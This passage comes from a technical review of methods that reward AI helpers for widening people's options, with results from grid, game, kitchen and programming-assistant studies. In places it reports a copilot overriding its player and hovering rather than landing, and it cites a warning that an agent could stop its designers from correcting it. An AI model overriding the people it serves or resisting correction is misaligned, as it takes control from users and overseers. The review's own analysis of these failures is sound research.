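In tag, a group of chasers tries to catch the recipient in a continuous space, and helpers can get in the chasers' way. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the chasers and the recipient without helpers. They then trained helpers using the recipient's immediate choice as the reward. To speed up learning, they added a small penalty for leaving the playing area. For comparison, they trained other helpers on the recipient's reward, which in practice meant a large penalty for every catch.

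| Helpers | Catches per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Trained on the recipient's reward | 6.94 |
| Trained on the recipient's immediate choice | 2.87 |

Helpers trained on choice reduced the number of catches by 62%, and helpers trained on the recipient's reward by only 8%.

This seems odd because the second group was trained on the outcome reported in the table, and no other reward can beat that one if training finds the best policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often the helpers receive useful feedback. A penalty for catches arrives only when a catch happens, and a helper must then work out which of its many earlier moves could have prevented it. Immediate choice changes at every step, so a helper learns at once whether a move helped or hurt the recipient.

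If that is right, the result shows that choice is easy to learn from, but it is weaker evidence that choice is the right thing to aim for. A designer who knew the recipient's goal could also write a reward that arrives at every step, such as the distance to the nearest chaser. Helpers trained on that reward would be a tougher comparison and might do almost as well as the helpers rewarded for choice. The result still has some practical value, because a score that needs no knowledge of the goal did better than a goal-based reward that a designer might well have tried first.

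### Sharing resources

The last experiment tests how a helper allocates resources, rather than chasing or blocking. Helpers trained on choice had failure rates of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.336 for random allocation and 0.081 for a helper trained with supervision. The spreads around these averages are too large to rank the choice-trained helpers above the supervised one. The results do suggest that both kinds of helper are much better than random allocation, and that scores based on choice can be useful outside movement tasks.

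### How much the recipient's policy gives away

In foraging and tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed immediate choice from the recipient's actual policy, which a helper outside the experiment would have to estimate. Using the actual policy removes estimation error, but it also makes the helper's reward depend partly on what the recipient wants, because the recipient learned that policy from its own reward. A recipient that has learned to avoid chasers will probably settle on one escape route when a chaser comes close, which lowers the policy's entropy, while a recipient that didn't mind being caught would have no reason to do so. The helper's reward in tag may therefore contain a fair amount of information about the recipient's goal, even though nobody wrote the goal into it.

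Using this information is fair, since a helper could in principle get it by watching. But it makes "without knowing the goal" true in a weaker sense in these two games than in a method that counts the cells a recipient could physically reach.

Estimation error could also teach the helper the wrong behavior. If a network assigns equal probability to every action in situations it hasn't seen before, those situations score 100% of the maximum, while successful foraging scores only 55.3%. A helper trained on such estimates might learn to lead the recipient into unfamiliar situations instead of to apples.

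Freezing the recipient also makes the task easier because the recipient can't learn to rely on the helper, work around it or distrust it, so the helper faces the same behaviour in every episode. In the blocked corridor, freezing probably makes the outcome look worse than it would with a recipient that learned to lure the helper away. In foraging, it probably makes the outcome look better, because the recipient had learned to work with a competent partner before it met the helper. All the recipients were simulated, so the experiments give no direct evidence about people.

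### Later attempts

Few people seem to have trained helpers on these scores since. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), a short anonymous project report, tried this in a new grid, where a wall with two doors separates the recipient from its goal and there is only one key. The helper sees an image of the grid with the goal masked out. During training the goal was usually in the top row.

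A helper rewarded for bringing the recipient closer to its goal learned to help only with common goals. In tests of ten episodes each, the recipient reached its goal six times when the goal was in the top row and never when it was usually in the bottom row. A choice-based reward should avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on where goals tend to be. But the helper trained on such a reward learned almost nothing. After a million training steps, episodes still ran to about the 1,000-step limit.

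This is weak evidence against the approach because the project report raises doubts about its own implementation of the reward and doesn't give the look-ahead horizon, which determined whether the method worked in the original grids. The result does suggest the method may take some care to get working.

Yang and colleagues trained helpers on the recipient's effective empowerment, not on its choice, in small grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 56% of randomly generated layouts, depending on what the helper could do, it left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a helper acting at random did. On one layout, the helper sometimes moved boxes to form a narrow passage and then stood in it. In the blocked corridor, a longer horizon brought the lost options into the helper's score because the blocked agent was the recipient. A bystander's options don't enter the score at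 any horizon, so tuning the horizon gives the helper no reason to leave the passage open. The same is true of a helper trained on the recipient's choice.

Most of the later work on helping without inferring goals scores the effect of a person's actions instead of the number or variety of states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains assistants on effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to assistants that write text or code. Its training data comes from people working without an assistant. At a given point in a person's text, the method finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write it. The person writes whatever is hard to predict, such as the important design decisions in a program.

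The rule's justification is an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of the text, but in practice the rule is close to immediate choice, because the writer's next step has little entropy when the next words are highly predictable. A helper in tag uses the score to try to create situations in which the recipient's next move is open, whereas this assistant uses it to find places where the writer's next words are predictable, and writes those words itself.

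## Do cheap measures work with human users?

Two studies have tested easily computed scores with people instead of simulated recipients. Du and colleagues trained a copilot for a spacecraft-landing game with a bonus for the spread of simulated end states, and 20 players landed about twice as often with it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a programming assistant trained to write only what a language model could easily predict, which 14 of 18 programmers preferred to an untrained assistant. Both studies are small, and neither shows clearly that people ended up with more options. The spread of end states has also performed poorly in simulations of harder tasks.

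### A bonus for the spread of end states

Du and colleagues call their method Assistance via Empowerment. The helper's reward has two parts:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) + c\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s)$$

The task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ covers whatever the designer can specify without knowing the person's goal, such as a penalty for collisions. The second part is an estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by $c$.

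In a small grid, the helper can estimate empowerment by counting end states. Du and colleagues needed a faster method that also worked with continuous positions, because they wanted the helper to learn while a person was playing. From each state, they simulated a few random action sequences (10 in the landing game) and took the variance of the end states. This avoids searching for the best way of choosing actions, but it still requires a simulator and needs more samples as the number of possible actions grows.

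They checked the substitute on a pendulum, a system simple enough that its empowerment can be calculated. The substitute and empowerment both peak when the pendulum is upright, where a small push decides which way it falls, and both are low when it has too little energy to swing over the top.

### Where variance and counting part

Unlike a count of the end points, variance depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a person moves along a line and is equally likely to end up at any of the possible end points. In one layout these are only 0 and 10, and in another they are all the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

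| Possible end points | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 25 | 1 bit |
| 0, 1, 2, … 10 | 10 | 3.46 bits |

The second layout contains both end points of the first and nine more cells between them. A helper that maximises variance would still prefer the first layout, and in the second it could raise its score by blocking those nine cells.

Noise also raises variance. The variance of the end state $S$ splits into a part due to the actions $A$ and a part due to chance:

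$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid A)\right]$$

Du and colleagues assume that the noise is homogeneous (equally strong in every state) and that the signal-to-noise ratio is high (actions affect the outcome much more than chance does). The last term then adds the same small amount in every state, so it doesn't change which state scores highest.

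To see what happens otherwise, suppose a sailor can stay in a sheltered bay or go out to sea. In both places, the sailor's choices contribute a variance of 4 to the boat's final position. Noise adds 1 in the bay and 16 at sea, for totals of 5 and 20, so a helper that scores variance would send the boat out to sea. If the noise and the effects of the choices both follow a bell curve, the mutual information is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of total variance to noise variance, which is 1.16 bits in the bay and 0.16 bits at sea.

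Random action sequences also cause errors, because the actions tend to cancel out. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started, although it could have gone 100. The spread of end points therefore barely reflects the places that a person can reach only by acting with a purpose.

### The blocked grid

Du and colleagues tested both versions of their helper in the grid where heavy blocks hem in a simulated person. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

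| Helper | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
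| Helper that knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The variance helper was nearly as reliable as the one that counted end states, but slower. From the centre, the person needed about three and a half times as many steps with its help as with a helper that knew the goal. In the one failure, the inaccurate score probably led the helper to put a block on the goal, which Du and colleagues say can happen occasionally.

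Du and colleagues also point out that goal inference and empowerment could work together. When a helper using goal inference has left a block on the goal, moving it away would raise the person's empowerment. A helper could therefore infer goals by default and switch to widening the person's options when they get stuck. The paper leaves this for future work.

### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

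Du and colleagues ran their study with people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A program called a copilot shares the controls and can replace the player's input with its own. It normally does so only when it estimates that the player's action is worse than the best available one by more than a set margin.

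The copilot observes the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. Its task reward depends on landing between the flags, so it can learn to guess the landing site from what the player does. The study therefore tests whether the bonus adds anything to a reward that already reflects the goal, not how a helper that learns from the bonus alone would perform.

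Du and colleagues first tested the copilots with flawed simulated pilots. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time succeeded in 30.7% of attempts with a copilot trained with the bonus, and in 8.5% with one trained without it. The pilot alone succeeded in 11.6%, so the copilot trained without the bonus slightly lowered its success rate. The two copilots were about equal, at 37.3% and 38.4%, with a pilot that tended to repeat its last input. Both had low success rates with a pilot that did nothing and with one that never used the main thruster, but the bonus helped in both cases.

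Twenty people then played 25 practice games each, followed by 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the copilots differed. Each copilot had first trained for 500 games alongside a simulated pilot, and it kept learning from the person as they played. Du and colleagues varied which copilot people played with first, because players improve with practice.

People landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one with the bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

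The survey results are weaker. People rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 to 7. With seven comparisons, at least one is fairly likely to look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Only the difference for the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier remained significant (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). The ratings for having sufficient control were 4.7 and 3.6, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.175. When asked which copilot they preferred, people gave an average of 4.9 out of 7 in favour of the bonus, and the most common answer was 7.

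So there is good evidence that players landed more often, but not that they felt more in control, which was much of the reason for using empowerment. People can succeed more often while feeling less in control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people operated a robot arm, and their sense of agency fell as the robot did more of the movement towards the goal.

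The copilot learned from the bonus to keep the lander slow and steady. This makes sense because a fast-falling lander will hit the ground in much the same place whichever thrusters fire, while a steady one can still go several ways. Players said they had less use of the side thrusters, but most managed to work with the copilot and steer to the site.

A bonus for low speed and little tilt might have worked just as well. Du and colleagues reasonably see it as an advantage that nobody had to write such a rule, but they didn't compare the two. Their bonus may also help mainly by speeding up learning, since it arrives at every step, much as immediate choice did in tag, while the reward for landing arrives at the end of a game. If so, a copilot without the bonus might catch up given more than a few hundred games.

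### Why the copilot may refuse to land

The copilot favored stability more as Du and colleagues increased the weight on the bonus. When they set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered in the air.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a landing is worth 100 points, the variance around a steady hover is 50, and the discount factor is 0.99. Landing ends the game and with it the bonus, while hovering indefinitely brings in a discounted total of

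$$\frac{c \times 50}{1 - 0.99} = 5{,}000\,c$$

The copilot should land if the weight is 0.001, which makes hovering worth 5 points, but stay up if the weight is 0.1, which makes hovering worth 500.

As in the blocked corridor, the person wants to reach a state from which little else is possible. But a longer look-ahead horizon can't help here, because the game ends once the lander is down.

The bonus also doesn't distinguish the player's control from the copilot's. Both use the same thrusters, so the random trajectories measure what anyone at the controls could do with the lander. A copilot can therefore ignore the player completely without losing any of the bonus, as long as the lander stays manoeuvrable.

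Du and colleagues avoided hovering by choosing a small weight. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots, and 0.001 performed best. But they chose the weight by counting landings, which assumes that the player wants to land. A designer who didn't know the goal couldn't choose the weight this way.

### Harder tasks, with simulated people

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares an assistant that uses the variance score with one trained on a learned estimate of effective empowerment. The first comparison uses the blocked grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, both assistants eventually did about equally well, but the variance assistant learned faster. With more blocks, the assistant using the learned estimate did much better, and the variance assistant did worse than one that acted at random. Goal inference also failed on all but the easiest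 version, so these results give no reason to return to it.

The second comparison uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person imitates recorded behaviour, and the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Learned estimate | Reward inference | Variance | Random assistant |
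|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The variance assistant scored below the random one in all three kitchens, although the difference in Coordination Ring is small enough to be chance. It scored far below the random one in Cramped Room, where the person has to pass ingredients and dishes through a narrow space, and an assistant that gets this wrong can stop nearly all the cooking.

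The results don't establish why variance did so badly. One plausible reason is that cooking takes many steps in the right order, which random action sequences almost never complete. The spread of their end states would then mostly reflect how freely the cook can walk around, and an assistant could increase that spread by staying out of the way without passing the cook anything. The same problem could arise in a 5 × 5 grid with 10 blocks, where random moves rarely get far.

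The assistant trained on the learned estimate behaved differently in Coordination Ring. It waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the fuller pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the person gave the person's action more effect on what happened next.

In a further test in the grid, an assistant that chose the action that most raised the score at the next step did far worse than one that planned for later steps. In another, the assistant learned better when the estimate took account of its own action, especially with many blocks. Franzmeyer and colleagues also condition entropic choice on the helper's actions, though for a different reason.

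The comparison is strong evidence against using the variance of random end states beyond simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about discrete or entropic choice, which it didn't include. It also involved no real people, so the lander study is still the only evidence of how the variance score works with human users.

### Leaving the unpredictable text to the person

Programming assistants often write a large block of code that begins well and then commits the programmer to something they didn't want. An assistant that doesn't know the programmer's intention needs a way to decide where to stop.

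In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the assistant learns to stop where the text is no longer predictable enough. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to each possible next token. From a random point in a program, the assistant learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{p}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

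where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that a language model gives to the text that actually follows, and $\eta$ is a threshold.

Suppose an unfinished program ends with "for i in range(". The model assigns the next three tokens, "n", ")" and ":", probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. Their joint probability is 0.93, or 0.10 bits of surprise. The first token inside the loop has a probability of 0.5, raising the total to 1.10 bits. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the contents of the loop to the programmer.

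The model that supplies the probabilities is deliberately given only the code so far, not the problem that the program is meant to solve. If its input included the problem, it might assign high probability to the whole solution, and the assistant would then learn to write all of it.

The link to immediate choice comes from a bound on effective empowerment. If $X$ is the person's next token and $F$ is the future text, then

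$$I(X;F) = H(X) - H(X \mid F) \le H(X)$$

and $H(X)$ is immediate choice, with tokens as the actions. The method doesn't compute this entropy by going through every possible token. It uses the surprise of the one token that the person wrote. If a person writes one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the surprise is 0.15 bits for the first and 3.32 bits for the second. The average is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy. A single token can therefore give a misleading value, but the values are right on average if the model's probabilities match the person's.

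A helper rewarded for giving the recipient immediate choice may gain by making the recipient undecided. Using the entropy as a stopping rule instead avoids this problem, because this assistant learns from finished programs and can't raise any score by confusing the programmer. But the assistant also doesn't plan ahead to give the programmer better options later.

Entropy also treats all unpredictable text alike. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", the choice is worth 1 bit, the same as an even choice between two algorithms. Just as immediate choice counts two ways of staying put in the corner of a grid as different actions, here it counts two spellings of the same program as different choices. The opposite error, giving little weight to a choice that matters, is probably worse. If a model is 95% sure that a list should be in ascending order, the assistant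 may write that part, and a programmer who wanted descending order has to notice the mistake.

### Results with simulated programmers

The method is meant for text written by people, but the experiments used programs written by language models instead. In the main experiment, the training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B. The same model then simulated the programmer on 554 new problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion before adding at most 10 tokens of its own. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer.

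They compared the predictability rule with untrained assistants, some with a length limit, and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Assistant model | Gemma programmer: predictability rule | Gemma programmer: best alternative | Llama programmer: predictability rule | Llama programmer: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
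| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The predictability rule came first in all six comparisons, although the 2-point lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer could easily be chance. It also came first on a score that gives less credit for a correct program when the programmer had to read or write more text. Assistants trained on continuations of random length did worse in the experiments that included them, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from writing short suggestions.

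The original abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. In the detailed results with the Gemma programmer, the improvement over the assistant trained to write 20 tokens is about 117%. The abstract of the version published in 2026 omits the 192% figure. A bigger problem is that the results don't include the simulated programmer working alone. The rule clearly beats the other assistants, but some of them may have hindered the programmer, so it is hard to tell how much the rule helps compared with no assistant.

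The simulations also show that acceptance rates are a poor predictor of success. When Llama-3.1-8B assisted the Llama programmer, the programmer accepted 53.7% of suggestions from an untrained version limited to 10 tokens and 31.7% with the predictability rule. It solved 15.6% of the problems with the untrained version and 28.2% with the predictability rule.

### Results with real programmers

Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the predictability rule, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which during the study.

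| Measure | Predictability rule | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

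The preference for the trained assistant is reasonably convincing for such a small study. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance could be due to chance (p = 0.240).

People accepted the trained assistant's suggestions at a 31% higher relative rate, but they rejected more than nine in ten from either assistant. Because the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted about 17 each from it, compared with about 21 from the untrained one. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant, but its suggestions were about half as long. People may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted them less.

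One could test this by comparing the trained assistant with one that makes equally few and equally short suggestions but stops at arbitrary points. The simulations included a similar comparison, but the user study didn't. The study also doesn't report participants' success rates, which would have been hard to interpret because everyone had already worked on the same problem for 25 minutes.

The threshold differed too. The simulations with the Gemma programmer used 0.32 bits, so a continuation had to have a probability of at least 80%. The user study used 4 bits, which requires only about 6%, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. If every token has a probability of 90%, the stricter threshold allows 2 tokens and the looser one allows 26. The assistant that people liked therefore allowed much less certain suggestions than the one that did well in the main simulations. The researchers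 chose the 4-bit threshold using feedback from users, whereas Du and colleagues chose the weight on the lander's bonus by counting simulated pilots' landings.

### Newer evidence

No larger user study of either score seems to have appeared by late 2026, but goal inference has since improved. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people controlled a robot with a new goal-inference method, with each of two older methods, and without help. Eleven preferred the new method, and one preferred to control the robot unaided. People complained that one older method resisted their inputs and that the other kept interrupting with the wrong goal. The study didn't include an assistant that widens options, but it suggests that the weak goal inference in Du and colleagues' grid is no longer the right comparison for one.

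Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that language model agents with higher effective empowerment tend to do better at their tasks. But they measured the agent's own control, and a capable agent can leave its user with very little control.

User preferences may not reveal when that happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. Most of the evidence from real users of the programming assistant is about what they liked and accepted. A future trial could also compare how often users attain the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance, a measure used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

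## How is attainable value estimated over many possible goals?

The third score that takes little compute, attainable value, averages the returns an agent could get for a sample of possible goals. Unlike a count of reachable states, this average rises when a goal becomes quicker to reach. A designer can also give likely goals more weight, but someone has to supply the goals.

### An agent's own future tasks

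Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used this kind of score to stop an agent from doing needless damage in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Breaking the vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reward for being able to carry out an unknown later task, which starts from the state the current task leaves.

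Each later task is to reach one particular goal state, and it pays 1 on arrival. Its value from state $s$ is the discount factor raised to the number of steps needed:

$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to goal $i$ by the best route, which may vary by chance. A goal that the agent can't reach is worth 0. The added reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

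where $F(i)$ is the probability of goal $i$ and $\beta$ is the weight on later tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and three equally likely goals are 1, 2 and 5 steps away. They are worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.59, so the average is 0.77. If the agent blocks the way to the last goal, the average falls to 0.57. If it opens a shortcut that brings the last goal within 3 steps, the average rises to 0.81. A count of the goals reachable within five steps would change when the goal is blocked but not when the shortcut opens, and a count of those reachable within two steps would not change in either case.

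The factor $D(s)$ stops the agent from gaining by delaying. With $\beta = 1$ and an average of 0.77, finishing gives a reward of 0.77 at once. Waiting in an equally good state gives 0.077 per step, which also adds up to 0.77 with discounting. The agent may still prefer to stay in a state that leaves more goals open than the finished task would.

To estimate the average, the agent draws a goal from $F$ and simulates the best route to it from the current state. It records the discounted reward if it arrives, or 0 if it runs out of time, and repeats this with other goals. Krakovna and colleagues used samples of 10 goals and made every state equally likely to be a goal. A sample that small will usually miss any particular goal, but the algorithm draws a new sample at every step, so the omissions should average out during training.

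Finding the best route to every goal takes the most computation. In small grids, the agent can keep a table of values. For larger grids, Krakovna and colleagues trained a single neural network that estimates the value from a state and a goal.

The experiments compared the added reward for future tasks with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the agent's goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither route lets the agent get back to the exact starting state, so the agent with the simpler reward lost that reward either way and took the quickest route. The agent rewarded for future tasks pushed the box aside, because some possible goals involved moving it again. With the neural network, this agent still pushed the box into the corner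 in about 22% of episodes. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the network reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason to use an average like this. In their assistance game, the person reveals the true reward only after a delay, and the assistant can't learn anything about it before then. If the person has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing it at each step, the best policy while waiting maximises the discounted sum of

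$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)\right]$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions and $V_R^*$ is the best return attainable under reward function $R$. They compare this to a driver without a customer, who waits where they could quickly pick up many of the likely ones. Krakovna and colleagues' reward is roughly the case in which every state is equally likely to be the goal.

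Both scores measure what the agent could do later, so they protect people only where their abilities overlap with the agent's. The scores can also put the agent in conflict with people. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with its designers might prevent them from correcting it.

### Other agents' prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's own prospects with those of others. In their basic setting, the helper completes its task first, and other agents then act in the environment it leaves behind. Those agents follow fixed policies. The helper has a set of possible value functions $V$, each giving the return that someone can expect from every state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. The functions can represent different agents, different possible goals of one agent, or a mixture. The helper's reward is

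$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the helper's own task, and $s'$ is terminal if the task ends there. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the caring coefficients. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the helper ignores everyone else, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$ it ignores its own task. Without discounting, the basic future-task reward is the special case in which every value function is the helper's own. The value functions also don't have to assume that the others act optimally, so they can reflect how people actually behave.

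In the conference version of *Be Considerate*, which has a different subtitle, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whose prospects the helper considers. A helper prepares food in a shared kitchen, and another agent uses the kitchen afterwards. The table gives the extra steps each agent needed, compared with doing its own task from the original state without considering anyone else.

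| Scenario | No added reward: helper, next agent | Helper's own prospects: helper, next agent | Next agent's prospects: helper, next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, both added rewards led the helper to close the fridge, so the food didn't spoil. After cooking with peanuts, a helper that considered only its own prospects cleaned the kitchen well enough for itself, but the next agent had an allergy and needed it disinfected. In the salt scenario, the tall helper put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter agent took longer to get it.

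In the cookie scenario, the helper turned on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next agent two steps. The reward therefore encourages active help as well as care. Under a variant that gives no credit for improvements, the helper would have no reason to turn on the oven.

### Craft World

Alamdari and colleagues studied the caring coefficients in Craft World, a grid where agents collect materials and build things in a factory. Two agents each want to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Agents lose 1 point per step. The helper goes first and can leave the key in one of two storage places or walk out with it.

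With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the helper kept the key and the second agent couldn't make its box. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, the helper put the key back on its way out. As $\alpha_2$ rose towards 7, it began to carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory and leave the key near the door that the second agent would use. It did this even though it lost another 12 points by leaving the extra wood, and the two agents' average reward fell.

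The fall makes sense because this experiment has no discounting. With both coefficients at 1, the helper maximises the sum of the two returns. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it will give up as many as 5 of its own points for the other agent to gain 1 point.

In a second experiment, both agents were in the grid at once. The helper received a share of the second agent's reward at every step instead of a single reward at the end, and it could no longer carry extra materials. The second agent followed a fixed routine and waited by a storage place if it needed the key. The table gives the results with $\alpha_1 = 1$.

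| Coefficient $\alpha_2$ | Helper's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Below the first threshold, the helper left with the key. If the helper returned it, the helper lost 1 point and the second agent gained 90, so the helper returned it as soon as $90\alpha_2$ exceeded 1, or $\alpha_2$ exceeded about 0.011. Above the second threshold, the helper let the second agent use the key first. The helper lost 8 points by doing this and the second agent gained 8, leaving the total unchanged, so it was worthwhile only if $\alpha_2$ was above 1.

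Almost any amount of caring is enough here because the second agent lost 100 points for failing. If it had lost 15 points, returning the key would have gained it only 5, and the first threshold would have been 0.2. If it had lost less than 10, the helper would have had no reason to return the key, because the second agent would have been better off failing than waiting.

In both experiments, the helper also knew exactly what the second agent wanted. The experiments show how the coefficients work, but not how well a helper does when it has to average over goals it is unsure about.

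### When the helper is unsure of the goal

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) came closer to testing this. They extended the reward to people who can see only part of the environment, so that $V$ depends on both the state and what the person has observed. In their simulated kitchen, a robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. Afterwards a person wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and looks first where each item used to be.

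The robot gave up 4 points to put everything back in its original place. Without the added reward, it left everything in the corner cupboard because that was quicker, and a person who wanted the dishes lost 7 points. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person could see everything, it put all the items in the other cupboard, which was closer for the person, and a person who wanted the utensils lost 1 point. Averaging over two goals worked here, but the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and both goals were on the robot's list.

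A high average can also leave someone with a bad outcome. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, six agents use a room one after another, each through its own door, and all want to play with a doll. A helper that maximised the expected return left the doll near most of the doors. A helper that considered only the worst case, the value function with the lowest return, put it where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. A helper that considered its own prospects left it by its own door.

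A related rule is to help the worst-off agent. The helper averages the returns over each agent's possible goals, then tries to raise the lowest average. Suppose one agent has two equally likely goals with returns of −2 and −20, for an average of −11, and another agent is certain to get −12. The helper would try to improve the −20 under the worst-case rule, but would try to help the second agent under the worst-off rule.

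The helper can use a different caring coefficient for each agent. In one example, a shortcut crosses an agent's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. When the owner's coefficient was 1, the helper walked around the garden. When it was 10, the helper gave up 50 points to build a fence, because another agent's crossing would have counted as a loss of 200 points. The fence also forced that other agent to take the longer path.

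The worst-off rule multiplies each agent's expected return by its coefficient and then takes the minimum, so when returns are positive, a higher coefficient makes the helper less likely to attend to that agent. For example, if two agents expect 10 and 12 points and have coefficients of 2 and 1, their weighted returns are 20 and 12. The helper attends to the second agent, even though the first is worse off and has the higher coefficient. When returns are negative, as in most of these examples, a higher coefficient makes the helper more likely to attend to an agent.

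### Protecting skills

A helper doesn't need value functions if it knows which skills others have and when they can use them. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill with a policy, a stopping rule and a set of states in which an agent can start it. Alamdari and colleagues reward the helper for finishing in a state where others can start their options. The added reward is $\alpha_2$ times the probability that the next option someone tries is available.

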